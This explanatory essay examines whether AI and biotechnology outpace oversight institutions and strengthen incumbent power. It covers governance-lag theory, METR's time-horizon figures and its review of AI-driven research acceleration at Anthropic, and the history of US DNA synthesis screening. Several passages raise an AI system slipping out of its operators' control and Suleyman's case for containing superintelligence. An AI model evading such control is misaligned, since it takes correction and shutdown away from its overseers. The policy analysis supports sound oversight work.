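# AI and Biotechnology: Lagging Oversight and the Reinforcement of Existing Power

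## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people use their minds for, such as writing, planning and recognising patterns. Biotechnology is the use of living things, or the molecules inside them, to make products such as medicines, vaccines and crops. Both fields have advanced quickly in the 2020s, and many observers think they change faster than the regulators, courts and treaty bodies that oversee them. Many also fear that the companies, states and elites already competing for power will take over these technologies and use them to strengthen their position.

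Either worry can stand without the other, but writers often join them into one argument for building new institutions. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. AI and biotechnology change faster than oversight institutions respond.
2. Until rules arrive, those already competing for power decide how the technology is used.
3. Competition penalises restraint, because a company or state that holds back alone loses ground to rivals that do not.
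4. The technology can make its holders' advantage last.
5. So, without better institutions, the likely results are catastrophe, lasting domination by a few, or both.

A catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that its operators can no longer control, requires only slow rules and rivals who neglect safety, even if none of them wins. For lasting domination, a few holders must gain control of the technology and keep others away from it, which could happen without any accident. Someone who accepts the first three steps of the argument but doubts that the advantage would last should still worry about catastrophe, and should expect rivals to overtake the winners in time.

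The two outcomes are partly in tension, because incumbents don't control a dangerous tool that anyone can get, and keeping it to themselves would reduce the number of people who could misuse it. Both outcomes can occur together only if the technology spreads unevenly, for instance if a few companies own the best AI and everyone else can download last year's. The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that better institutions would restrain whoever is strongest, but a powerful overseer might itself become the strongest party.

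### Oversight and power are separate questions

An oversight institution is a body with some authority to inspect, permit, restrict or punish the development or use of a technology. Examples include medicines regulators, courts, treaty bodies and independent inspectors with a right of entry. A company's own safety policy does not count, however strict, because the company can rewrite it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such policies for their most advanced AI in 2025, and most risk management was still voluntary.

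Founding a public body does not guarantee effective oversight either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI by 31 August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on testing systems, verifying compliance and holding anyone to account. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study used public information, so it may have missed arrangements that governments have not disclosed. The pattern is still plausible, because opening an office is easier than staffing it with people who can test a model.

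Governance lag is the time between a capability or harm appearing and an enforceable rule that covers it. The "pacing problem" is legal scholars' term for the claim that technology persistently changes faster than law can. Not all of this delay is due to negligence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data leaves society exposed. A regulator who spends a year finding out which safeguard works adds a year to the lag, but that delay may be justified.

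Lag can also end for some people and continue for others. The US government's new policy on checking orders for synthetic DNA covers only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, discusses this limit in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The coverage gap of an existing rule is the set of people, firms or uses it does not reach.

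A power structure is the lasting arrangement that determines who can command, exclude or outcompete whom, within and between states and firms. It includes an army's chain of command and a patent that keeps rivals out of a market. Absorption is the process by which those who already hold power gain control of a new technology and use it to keep or extend that power. A ruling party absorbs AI when it reserves the best systems for its own police. Merely using a technology, as a tax office does when it sorts its letters with AI, is not absorption.

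Lag concerns when rules arrive, and absorption concerns who ends up in control. Any combination is possible, as four invented cases show.

| | Power widely held | Power narrowly held |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight fast | A health ministry licenses a new gene therapy within a year and obliges its inventor to share the method with any qualified hospital for a fixed fee. Forty hospitals offer it. | A government regulates powerful AI within a month. Only its security service and two favoured contractors may run the best models, and they use them to track the opposition. |
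| Oversight slow | Lawmakers ignore desktop DNA printers for eight years. Hundreds of small firms and clubs buy them, the old suppliers lose their market, and nobody checks what the newcomers print. | Lawmakers take eight years to regulate AI in insurance. By then the largest insurer has bought up the medical data, priced its rivals out and helped to draft the bill. |

The government that reserves AI for its security service regulates with almost no lag, and its speed let it shut everyone else out. In the case of the DNA printers, slow lawmaking let newcomers enter the field, break the incumbents' hold and create a safety problem. So evidence that rules come late is not evidence that the powerful are gaining, and cutting the delay would not by itself spread power. The argument that oversight lags and existing power is reinforced needs separate support for each claim.

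### The technologies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software and explaining a chemistry paper. Its developer makes it by running vast amounts of data through a program and adjusting the numbers inside, called weights, until the output is useful. The World Internet Conference defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of computing power, so the line moves as models improve. There is also no agreed size at which a model counts as frontier. Developers also build agents, which combine a model with planning, memory and access to other software to carry out long tasks largely by themselves.

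An AI tool for biological design is usually narrower than a chatbot. Developers train it on biological data, such as gene sequences, and it can sort that data or propose new molecules. Steph Guerra, a biologist who works on policy at the research institute RAND, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that some of these tools produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. Bengio and colleagues note that the designs often fail to work as intended and need laboratory testing, although testing them is still much faster than devising each one by hand.

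DNA carries instructions in a string of four chemical units, so a scientist can write out any stretch of it as text. Customers routinely send such text to synthesis companies, which build the molecule and ship it to them. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes these companies as the final check before a dangerous sequence becomes a real substance. In this check, called synthesis screening, the company examines the order and the customer who placed it before supplying the material. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a US government page, calls synthetic DNA and RNA fundamental to the country's biotechnology but warns of deliberate and accidental misuse.

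### Why people pair AI with biology

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes AI, biological data and manufacturing as layers of a single stack. AI generates designs, the data makes those designs valuable, and manufacturing, which includes DNA synthesis, turns them into physical products. Each layer is useful alone, but the risk that concerns the researchers comes from combining them.

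Both fields are dual use, meaning the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Bengio and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic. Because the same tool can do both, overseers cannot ban the dangerous tools and permit only the helpful ones.

Both technologies are also getting cheaper, at least in parts. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), put the price of a DNA synthesiser small enough for a garage bench at a few tens of thousands of dollars. Other costs have not fallen. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues, so only rich organisations can build a frontier model, even where using one costs little. In medicine, the largest costs come later in development.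 The Belfer researchers report that the number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012. Cheaper design may not change that much while animal tests and clinical trials stay expensive. It can let more laboratories design drugs, but a small one with a promising molecule will probably still need a wealthy partner to test it, which can leave incumbents in control of that stage.

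Copying is harder to control because some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone can then download the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. In the November update of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Biological tools raise much the same problem. In the review reported in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, researchers rated 13 of 57 leading tools as being of high concern. Bengio and colleagues add that 61.5 per cent of those 13, or eight tools, were fully open source. Laboratories and trained staff can't be copied like files, and the Belfer researchers still count them as barriers to misuse, though weakening ones.

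Finally, AI speeds up biology itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, distinguishes two effects. A frontier model can help a beginner choose, run and interpret specialist tools, so that less expertise is needed to do what biologists can already do. It can also help an expert design things that nobody could make before. Much of the brief is about what may happen, and it describes the work as preliminary. But Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have already used a biological AI model to design from scratch a significantly modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people.

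AI and biotechnology are only partly comparable. A frontier model can write software or run an office, and most of its effects on who holds power have nothing to do with biology. Biotechnology at some point requires physical materials, which an inspector can find and count. So evidence that oversight of one has failed is weak evidence about oversight of the other.

### Wilson's remark and Suleyman's containment

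The biologist Edward O. Wilson summed up the worry about lag in a much-quoted remark on 9 September 2009, when he appeared at Harvard's Sanders Theatre with James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The moderator, Robert Krulwich, asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson said yes, if people are honest and smart. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he said the trouble was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He thought this combination was terrifically dangerous and close to a crisis.

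The remark gives the joint argument little support. Wilson did not mention AI, and the cure he proposed was self-knowledge, a rational answer to the old philosophical questions about where people come from and where they are going. In a later talk, *What Is Human Nature?*, he gave banks and religions as examples of medieval institutions, but neither exists to oversee technology. He also did not discuss who holds the god-like technology, which is the entire concern about absorption.

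Later writers made the complaint more specific. In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Metzl treats genetics, biotechnology and AI as intersecting revolutions and criticizes the uneven standards for them, which are tough in some jurisdictions, weak in others and absent in the rest. This gap in coverage between countries could persist even if every national regulator acted quickly.

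Mustafa Suleyman comes closest to the full argument. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and wrote *The Coming Wave* with the publisher Michael Bhaskar. The book's central term is containment, which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) defines as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. The word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), but Suleyman applies it to technologies. Suleyman and Bhaskar use it to mean something broader than regulation, a set of interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms that range from code and DNA to international treaties.

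They doubt that anyone can achieve it. They argue that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. They expect AI and synthetic biology (the design or redesign of organisms) to be even harder to hold back, because these technologies have many uses, improve very fast, allow small causes to have outsized effects and increasingly run without supervision. Geopolitical rivalry, profit and an open research culture all push developers to continue.

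The historical claim is weaker than it looks. People tend to call a technology foundational because it spread, so a survey of foundational technologies will find few that anyone contained. A fair test would also have to include technologies that stayed rare.

Suleyman and Bhaskar also trace domination to attempts at oversight, whereas the joint argument traces it to a lack of oversight. They argue that if the technologies spread freely, someone may cause a catastrophe, but if governments try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time, the result is a surveillance dystopia. They expect the new technologies to create vast companies and prop up authoritarian rulers, but also to equip small groups to live outside existing structures. Their account therefore supports the claim that lag is dangerous, but only partly supports the claim about absorption.

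The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" but ends by insisting that, for everyone's sake, containment must be possible. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review complains that the book overstates the threat and then proposes remedies that Suleyman admits are unrealistic. Suleyman also has an interest in the matter, because he builds AI and in 2023 was urging the US government to license powerful systems. An established company can usually afford a licence more easily than a newcomer can.

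In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Microsoft AI, Suleyman (2025) narrows the term "containment" to superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance. Containment here means securing and controlling the system itself. Suleyman distinguishes this from alignment, which means making the system care enough about people not to harm them. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep doing both for ever, and Suleyman admits to having met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how to do so. Suleyman also concedes that developers of less safe models may be able to move faster than careful ones.

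## Governance lag: what it is, how to measure it, and whether it is real

The joint argument starts from the claim that AI and biotechnology change faster than oversight institutions respond. Writers made the same complaint about factory machinery a century ago. Three versions of this claim are still in use, with different predictions.

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, wrote in *Social Change* (1922) that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Usually machinery and other material things change first, and the laws and customs that govern them follow years later, a delay he called cultural lag. One of his main examples was the industrial accident. American factories filled with fast, dangerous machines after about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer under rules that judges had made for simple tools and small workshops, and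 usually lost. Most states did not pass workmen's compensation laws until the 1910s. In "Cultural Lag as Theory" (1957), Ogburn wrote that anyone who alleges a lag must show that two things once fitted each other, give dates at which one changed before or more than the other, and show that the fit worsened as a result. For AI, the dates are easy to find, but a worse fit is harder to show because an old law sometimes handles a new machine well.

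David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why even a well-run government may act late. The problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that officials could easily steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, customers have arranged their lives around it, and changing it is expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission of the 1900s thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Working faster would not have helped the commission foresee more. He therefore put little faith in forecasting and advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could later reverse.

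Gary Marchant, a law professor in Arizona, set out the strong form of the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two colleagues. He argued that statutes assume a fixed state of technology, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them have been getting slower.

The lag Ogburn described can close, as it did when U.S. states passed workers' compensation laws. Collingridge's dilemma implies that regulating too early can do as much harm as regulating too late. Marchant predicts that the gap between technology and law will keep growing. A list of late laws cannot establish this, because it leaves out the laws that came in time.

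### Where the time goes

A single figure for governance lag adds together four delays that have different causes:

- Recognition lasts from the first appearance of a capability or harm until someone with authority knows of it.
- Decision lasts from then until that authority adopts a rule.
- Implementation lasts until the rule binds people, which may mean waiting for a start date, written guidance or a new office.
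- Enforcement lasts until somebody checks compliance and can punish a breach.

Liu's (2026) article on robots and other machines that run on AI, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives a useful rule for deciding when a lag ends. A new enforceable duty, a formal review or money that reaches the people affected counts as a response, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not. Liu also adds a delay missing from the list above, the time before compensation or retraining reaches those who lose from the change.

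Recognition can be slow even when the technology is visible. Liu's example is a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people continue to pick and pack. Employment figures do not change because everyone keeps a job, but the work, the hours and perhaps the pay do. With frontier AI, often only the company has the evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report in August 2026 on the risk that AI would automate AI research. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed it with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.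 No legislature could have acted on the finding sooner, however quick its procedures, unless it had its own way to see the data.

Lag is measured in months, and a coverage gap as a share of deployments. Liu points out that officials may respond quickly to every deployment they can see and still be far behind if companies report only a small fraction of deployments.

### The arithmetic of a late rule

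The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

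If such a measure doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to make, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) while the rule is being made. METR put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, and more recent estimates are about half that. The EU's AI Act took roughly forty months from proposal to entry into force.

| Time to make the rule (L) | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.5 months |
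|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 20 months | 7 times | 52 times |
| 40 months | 52 times | 2,800 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period. If the horizon were five minutes when a government proposed a law, then by the end of a 40-month procedure it would be a little over four hours on the slower trend and about 230 hours on the faster one. Lawmakers on the faster trend would have to finish in 20 months to limit the growth to the slower trend's 52-fold.

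This does not mean that AI becomes 2,800 times as dangerous, because the multiple depends on the scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on that index corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon (at 80 per cent success). By that rule, the progress that multiplies the horizon by 52 adds about 29 points to the index. Both figures describe the same improvement in the same models, and neither scale measures harm.

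One of the researchers behind the measure explained in a note (METR, 2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. The horizon also measures a particular kind of work. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

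Danger also depends on factors that no such test includes, such as who has the model, what safeguards it carries, how good the defences are and, in biology, whether the user has a laboratory. The danger may stay flat through several doublings and then jump when a model supplies the last missing step. Legislators can still use the formula to get a rough sense of how out of date their evidence will be. By the time a committee votes on a law, the latest models will be many doublings beyond those it heard testimony about.

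### How fast AI is improving

Time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours. The trend is more certain, because it runs from seconds to many hours and a twofold error in one estimate hardly changes the slope. When METR (2026) replaced part of its task set in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new estimates fell inside the old confidence intervals.

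Several measures show progress speeding up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024, though it forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Two straight lines fitted those three best, and the line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was two to three times as steep as the line for ordinary models. That pattern looks more like a single change of method than steady acceleration.

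METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will sit a week-long test. The models also did worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its own research, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that its staff judged none of the results useful. Even so, one model was borderline on that task, whereas every model had clearly failed it a year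 earlier.

If AI now speeds up AI development, regulators will face a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The main evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They examined scores for unreleased models, computing power and headcount figures, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

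The estimate depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been catching up with other developers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff in informal polls said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence, since staff answered with little thought and their sense of their own productivity does not show that the company moves 12 times as fast.

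Outsiders cannot check the study's central judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, and METR disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing, but the regulated company still decided what the public could learn about its speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access for groups like METR is at the companies' discretion.

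How much of the speed-up came from AI is also open to dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't determine AI's share. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Spending also pays for staff and experiments, so the two findings need not conflict.

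Even without acceleration, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow 52-fold during a 40-month procedure. But acceleration matters a great deal for a law written for the models that will exist when it takes effect. If the time horizon's growth sped up from that rate by the same factor as Anthropic's index, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that factor would put the rise anywhere from about 380-fold to 65,000-fold. No legislature can plan for a range that wide, so a rule that depends on a capability forecast will probably need a built-in way to revise it.

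Naam doubts that the benchmarks describe real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers assign. From these data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible or ambiguous requests. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider might be up to ten times faster.

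A constant gap of that size would give regulators some extra time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real research work would trail the benchmark by roughly three years on the seven-month trend and a year and a half on the faster one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would give them longer. However, the 16-minute figure is based on 80 per cent success, which is more relevant to a manager who must rely on every result than to an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once. For the attacker, the longer tasks at which agents occasionally succeed matter more.

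### Existing law, slow adoption and deliberate delay

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that a new technology can cause into four kinds: new conduct may need a special rule, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may no longer serve a purpose. She rejects the idea of law as having fallen behind in a race, and where none of these problems arises, the law has nothing to catch up with. A person who uses a chatbot to swindle a pensioner commits fraud, and a company that sells a harmful medicine can be liable for it whether a chemist or an AI model designed the molecule. Counting AI-specific statutes is therefore a poor way to measure governance lag, because there may be no lag where existing law already covers the harm.

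This answers many everyday complaints about lag, but it works less well for catastrophes because courts award damages after the event. The American legal economist Steven Shavell argued in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit gives too little reason for care when the harm would exceed everything the defendant owns, or when victims may never trace it to a culprit. An engineered epidemic would meet both conditions. Liability also does little to shorten the time it takes to recognize a problem while a company withholds the evidence, since a victim has to suspect something before asking a court to order disclosure.

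In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, building products and individuals adopting them from the much slower spread of AI through an economy, as organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners took about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, above all where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals learn from such failures to adopt new tools slowly. If AI affects society only as it spreads, the d in the formula should be the doubling time of serious use rather than of a test score. That doubling time is longer, so regulators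 would have more time than METR's chart suggests.

The argument is persuasive for hospitals, banks and courts, where somebody must approve each new use. Liu concedes much of it for robots, which need capital, safety certificates and changes to the site before they can work. But Liu adds that once the robots are in place, a software update can give all of them a better model. One capable person with a downloaded model can also misuse it without waiting for the economy to reorganise. And AI companies are quick to adopt their own products, so the use of AI in AI research could spread faster than electrification did.

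Others doubt that slowness is the problem at all. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1925 public-health scientists were publicly warning that it would poison people. Its makers defended it and paid for most of the research on its safety. The federal government did not begin to force lead out of petrol until the 1970s, and banned it for road cars in 1996. The additive had scarcely changed in 70 years, so fast-moving technology cannot explain the delay. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cite the economist George Stigler's explanation for such cases, which is that a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

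Where firms or interest groups cause the delay, faster rule-making procedures will not cure it, but fast-moving technology still gives lobbyists an advantage. During a 12-month delay, a measure that doubles every seven months rises 3.3-fold, and one that doubles every three and a half months rises 11-fold. By then, a firm that delayed the law may have customers who would also object to it, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. Deliberate delay and fast technology therefore make each other worse, and a long lag is not by itself evidence of either.

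### Recombinant DNA and human embryos

Two of the most contentious techniques in biology since the 1970s came under at least partial oversight early. This is some evidence against the claim that law persistently fails to keep pace, because biology in this period should supply good examples if the claim is true.

In November 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California published a way to join pieces of DNA in a test tube and copy them in bacteria. This recombinant DNA alarmed some of the scientists who worked with it, and in July 1974 eleven of them, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. In June 1976,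 31 months after the paper and before any known harm to people, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the country's medical research, issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

Recognition took almost no time, because the people who made the discovery raised the alarm themselves. Decision was quick because NIH could attach conditions to its grants without an act of Congress. But because the guidelines relied on grant conditions, they did not bind private companies. Genentech, the first major firm to build its business on recombinant DNA, had opened two months before the guidelines were issued. In 1977 Congress debated bills to cover everyone but passed none, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed the rules on every laboratory in the city. Asilomar therefore combined a short lag with a wide coverage gap. The organisers had also left biological weapons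 off the agenda.

NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 as experience suggested that the early fears had been excessive. By Collingridge's reasoning, this was a success, because NIH acted while the technology was still easy to steer and used rules that were easy to loosen. Critics instead take the relaxation as proof that the scientists had overreacted. Frontier AI is similar in that it has few leading developers and they know one another, but no single funder pays for their work, and they already have products to sell.

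Britain was slower to regulate the use of human embryos. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and the Warnock Report of 1984 recommended a licensing authority and a ban on growing embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament enacted both recommendations in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the authority took up its powers in August 1991. Until then, medical bodies had run a voluntary licensing scheme.

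Whether this was early depends on the starting point. Clinics offered IVF for 13 years without a statutory regulator, but the 14-day limit became law long before anyone could break it. The first reports of human embryos kept alive for 12 or 13 days came in 2016, from two research teams that stopped because of the limit. For that capability, the lag was negative by at least 25 years. Parliament had not been especially fast, but L mattered only in relation to d, and embryo culture improved so slowly that a six-year debate did no harm.

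These cases count against the strong form of the pacing problem, in which law always falls behind technology. They don't rule out a weaker form, because neither technology was doubling by any measure every few months, and billions in revenue did not depend on how either was regulated.

A later gap in the British Act gives some idea of how much of the usual delay is unavoidable. The Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that it therefore did not cover embryos made by cloning, a technique that had not existed for human cells when Parliament debated the law. In Bennett Moses's terms, the rule reached too little. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, a practice hardly anyone at Westminster wanted to defend. In the 1980s, by contrast, members had been bitterly divided over embryo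 research, and that division accounts for the six years between the Warnock Report and the Act more than any limit on how fast Parliament can work.

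## How biotechnology oversight has kept up, and what AI adds

Both major American parties and the industry now support screening orders for synthetic DNA, a combination that Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, calls rare. Yet the US government took more than two decades to require anyone to screen. Nearly every step in that process has a date, so the delays can be traced.

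### From synthetic poliovirus to a binding rule

In 2002 researchers reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A skilled laboratory could now make a virus from its published sequence, without the sample that had previously been necessary. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) begin their history of American screening, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, with this result and describe what followed as a progression of reactive steps. Private developers moved first, writing screening software in the mid-2000s that synthesis companies could choose to use.

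Federal officials also knew of the risk early. According to a report by the genomics institute JCVI, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended in 2006 that the government issue screening guidelines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in November 2009, received 22 responses, and issued the final *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in October 2010. The guidance asked companies to check both the order and the customer, but no company had to comply. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the drafting, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group did much better at working out what people were ordering than why.

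Some specialists preferred voluntary guidance on principle. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that industry standards with government encouragement would work better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to revise when the technology changes. Later events suggest that voluntary guidance can become outdated as easily as a law. HHS did not replace its 2010 guidance until 2023, when laboratories could already buy benchtop machines that print DNA without an outside supplier. The newer guidance recommends that the makers of these machines also check sequences and customers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office in charge.

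Concern about AI then led within six months to a screening requirement that two decades of concern about biology had not produced. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the White House science office, OSTP, to write a screening framework, and OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024. Under the framework, anyone spending a federal life-science grant on synthetic DNA would have to buy from a supplier that followed it. The first requirements took effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

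Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House released the replacement, a policy known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. In the meantime, suppliers could not easily tell which rules applied. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the framework as already scrapped, but in October 2026 Ram was still warning that a stricter standard was due on the 13th and that the guidance needed to apply it had not appeared.

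| Period | What happened | Type of delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | From the poliovirus result to the advisory board's recommendation | Recognition | 4 years at most |
| 2006 to April 2024 | Voluntary guidance only | Decision | About 18 years |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | From the framework to its first duties | Implementation | 12 months |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | From the order to replace the framework to NSTM-6 | Decision, reopened | 18 months |
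| November 2026 to October 2027 | NSTM-6 takes effect in phases | Implementation | 11 months |

The decision stage accounts for more than three quarters of these 25 years. The figure for recognition is an upper limit, because the poliovirus result was public from the start and specialists understood its meaning immediately. The table leaves out enforcement because nobody has yet had a chance to punish a breach of NSTM-6.

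The speed of technical change explains little of this delay. The capability that alarmed people in 2002 still existed in 2012 and 2022, and a government could have written a rule for it at any point. Technical change did make the eventual task bigger. Synthesis companies can now make much longer sequences, up to whole viral and bacterial genomes, and benchtop machines let customers make sequences without them. This is the kind of worsening fit between technology and oversight that Ogburn's idea of lag requires. But most of it happened after the government had received its advisers' recommendation.

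### What NSTM-6 requires

From October 2027, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. According to NTI, to qualify, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, with software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

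The 2024 framework first applied to stretches of 200 nucleotides, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a tightening to 50 planned for October 2026. The 50-nucleotide threshold is a compromise, because a lower threshold covers more orders but also gives suppliers more false alarms to resolve, since shorter stretches are more likely to match something dangerous by coincidence.

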